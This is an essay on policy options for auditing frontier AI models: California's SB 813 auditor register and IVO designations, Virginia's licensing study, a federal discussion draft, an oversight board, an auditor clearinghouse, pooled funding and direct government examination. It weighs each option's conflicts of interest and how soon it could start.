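The law requires auditors to assign people with the necessary skills, but auditors don't have to pass an examination before registering. The law relies mainly on catching bad auditors after they register. Anyone can report misconduct, including the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. California's Government Operations Agency will be able to investigate an auditor and remove it from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. A removed auditor can no longer sell covered audits.

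The law treats accountants differently. Those who follow their profession's rules automatically meet the law's standards of independence and competence, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The profession's rules are strict about conflicts of interest, but they were not written to test whether a firm can find a way past a model's safeguards.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars people from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could sign a favourable report, apply to the developer the same day and start work there a week later.

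The law also covers only audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. California doesn't require frontier developers to have outside audits, so METR's voluntary reviews of Anthropic probably wouldn't count. A narrow definition can make an audit law much less effective. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

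Under the companion law, SB 813, the state will give some auditors a higher status, independent verification organisation (IVO), if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or ending it. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

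IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing a model, but an IVO could still hope for repeat business. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so both auditors in the earlier example could apply with the tests they used. The agency could reject one of the tests, but the law gives no method for deciding which is better. The Business Software Alliance objected that the bill didn't require minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods.

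SB 813 was originally much closer to product certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify models and withdraw certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. Developers would therefore have had a strong incentive both to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier.

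Legislators removed all of this and later dropped a plan for a state commission that would have written safety standards. The final law makes audits voluntary. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance complained that the law doesn't explain who identifies these standards, and that companies may feel they have to buy audits as a legal defence. If two audits of a developer reached opposite verdicts, the developer would naturally bring the favourable one to court, and the injured person might never learn of the other.

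### Licences in Virginia and Washington

Virginia has gone less far. According to the Transparency Coalition, HB 797 directed a state commission on technology to study how Virginia could license IVOs and to recommend legislation. The group expects a bill in early 2027. A licence could require auditors to prove their competence before they start work. California's register doesn't require this.

The most complete federal plan is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by two members of Congress (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and defines a large frontier developer as one with over $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the California committee's analysis, each large developer would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The Center for AI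 Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke licences. It could also refer audit findings to the attorney general.

The Center would also test models itself. Accreditors usually avoid doing the same work as the certifiers they oversee, because they would be judging their competitors, but here the overlap could help the Center spot weak audits. If an IVO reported that a model had resisted every attack and the Center's testers got past its safeguards in a day, the Center would know to investigate that IVO.

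The draft's standard for an acceptable risk is much weaker than its rules for auditors. A developer must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model will produce $10 billion of benefits a year and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. One estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.5%, an expected loss of $5 billion a year, and approves the developer's precautions. The other estimates 2%, an expected loss of $20 billion, and finds them inadequate. A few years without a catastrophe wouldn't show which IVO was right. Both could deserve their licences, so licensing alone wouldn't prevent this kind of disagreement.

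Congress has made little progress. On July 23, Obernolte and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the bill draws on the June draft, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it would also require independent audits. By September 17, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

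### An oversight board for auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. These firms must register with the board, which inspects a selection of their audits and can penalise poor work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

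Frontier AI has so few large developers that a board like this could review every audit, while an industrial accreditor may watch only one of a certifier's many audits each year. If ten developers each had two audits a year, the board's inspectors would have 20 to review. They could also repeat some of the tests without warning the auditor.

But under the PCAOB system, listed companies choose and pay their own auditors, so copying that system for AI would keep the same conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

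Giving such a board legal powers would take an act of Congress. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators create their own accreditation programme, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A biosecurity group could then qualify to assess biological risks without mastering cybersecurity. This could begin without a new law, but evaluators would be writing their own rules. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might apply for accreditation, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

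### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so developers would not choose their own. Fees from developers that opt in would pay for the system. Of the proposals, this one is closest to the reformed system in Gujarat.

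But assignment requires a reasonable number of auditors. If only four organisations can assess a frontier model, and two have business or personal ties to a developer, the clearinghouse has two left to choose from. The developer could expect the same auditor about every other time, and each auditor would know that it would probably audit that developer again. The clearinghouse might have to spend its first years training and funding new auditors, and the proposal includes money for newcomers.

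Voluntary fees are a more serious weakness, because a developer that expects a bad result has the least reason to join. Signatories of the White House Accord have promised to work with independent auditors, so the government could ask them to do so through the clearinghouse. Developers outside the accord could still choose their own auditors.

The Federation says that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it presents private auditors under federal oversight as a response. But the clearinghouse that assigns those auditors would also be federal, so officials who wanted to protect or punish a company could influence which auditor it received, unless the clearinghouse assigned auditors at random and published the procedure.

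A private fund could separate paying assessors from choosing them, without federal involvement. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one run by an independent non-profit, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool money. Assessors would need a track record of attacking AI systems and good security of their own, and the fund would approve evaluation methods that could change with the technology. According to the California committee, Anthropic has also suggested pooled or government funding for evaluators and exploring a licensing system for them.

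### Direct examination by governments

A government could use its own staff instead of private auditors to examine models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with Fable 5's safeguards. The inspectors whose visits reduced injury claims in California also worked for the government.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. In an essay quoted by the California committee, he wrote that the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards. He would leave the testing to a qualified third party, so someone would still have to decide who is qualified.

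With government examiners, a developer can't choose whichever examiner is most lenient. But governments compete with AI companies for a small number of experts, and nobody routinely checks the examiners. For example, outsiders couldn't judge the evidence behind the US order against Fable 5. Two governments could also reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and neither would have to accept the other's.

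The main proposals differ in who controls the auditors.

| Substitute | Who approves auditors | Who chooses and pays them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's laws | The state registers auditors and designates some as IVOs | The company being audited | The state |
| Great American AI Act draft | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The developer | The Center |
| Oversight board | The board, under standards the government approves | The developer, unless the payment rules change | The board |
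| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse chooses; fees from participating developers pay | Presumably the clearinghouse |
| Existing accreditors | Bodies such as ANAB and UKAS | The developer | The accreditor |
| Direct examination | The government hires its own staff | The government | The government |

### What could start soonest

Government testing has already started, and it could become more regular without a new institution. But unless a law set a schedule, officials could overlook a release.

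As a next step, existing accreditors could probably accredit laboratories to run fixed tests. They would need a published method and at least one laboratory willing to apply. This would make test results comparable, but developers would still choose the laboratory, and nobody would check the expert attacks that find new weaknesses.

California's rules for IVOs are due by the start of 2028 and its register by the start of 2029. At the release pace Epoch AI estimated, about seven major frontier models will come out between December 2026 and the start of 2029. Congress could also interfere with these plans. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would override state AI laws for three years. The draft's table of contents refers to state laws on developing AI models, so it is unclear whether the override would affect a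 register of auditors.

The oversight board, the federal licences and the clearinghouse would take longest, since Congress would have to act and the new body would then have to hire staff and write rules. But developers could adopt the most useful part of the clearinghouse by contract. They could pay into a common fund and let a non-profit pick the auditor at random from a published list, record each audit before it began, and drop auditors whose work failed a re-check. This could start within months if a few large developers agreed. They could leave whenever they liked, though, and nobody would check the non-profit.
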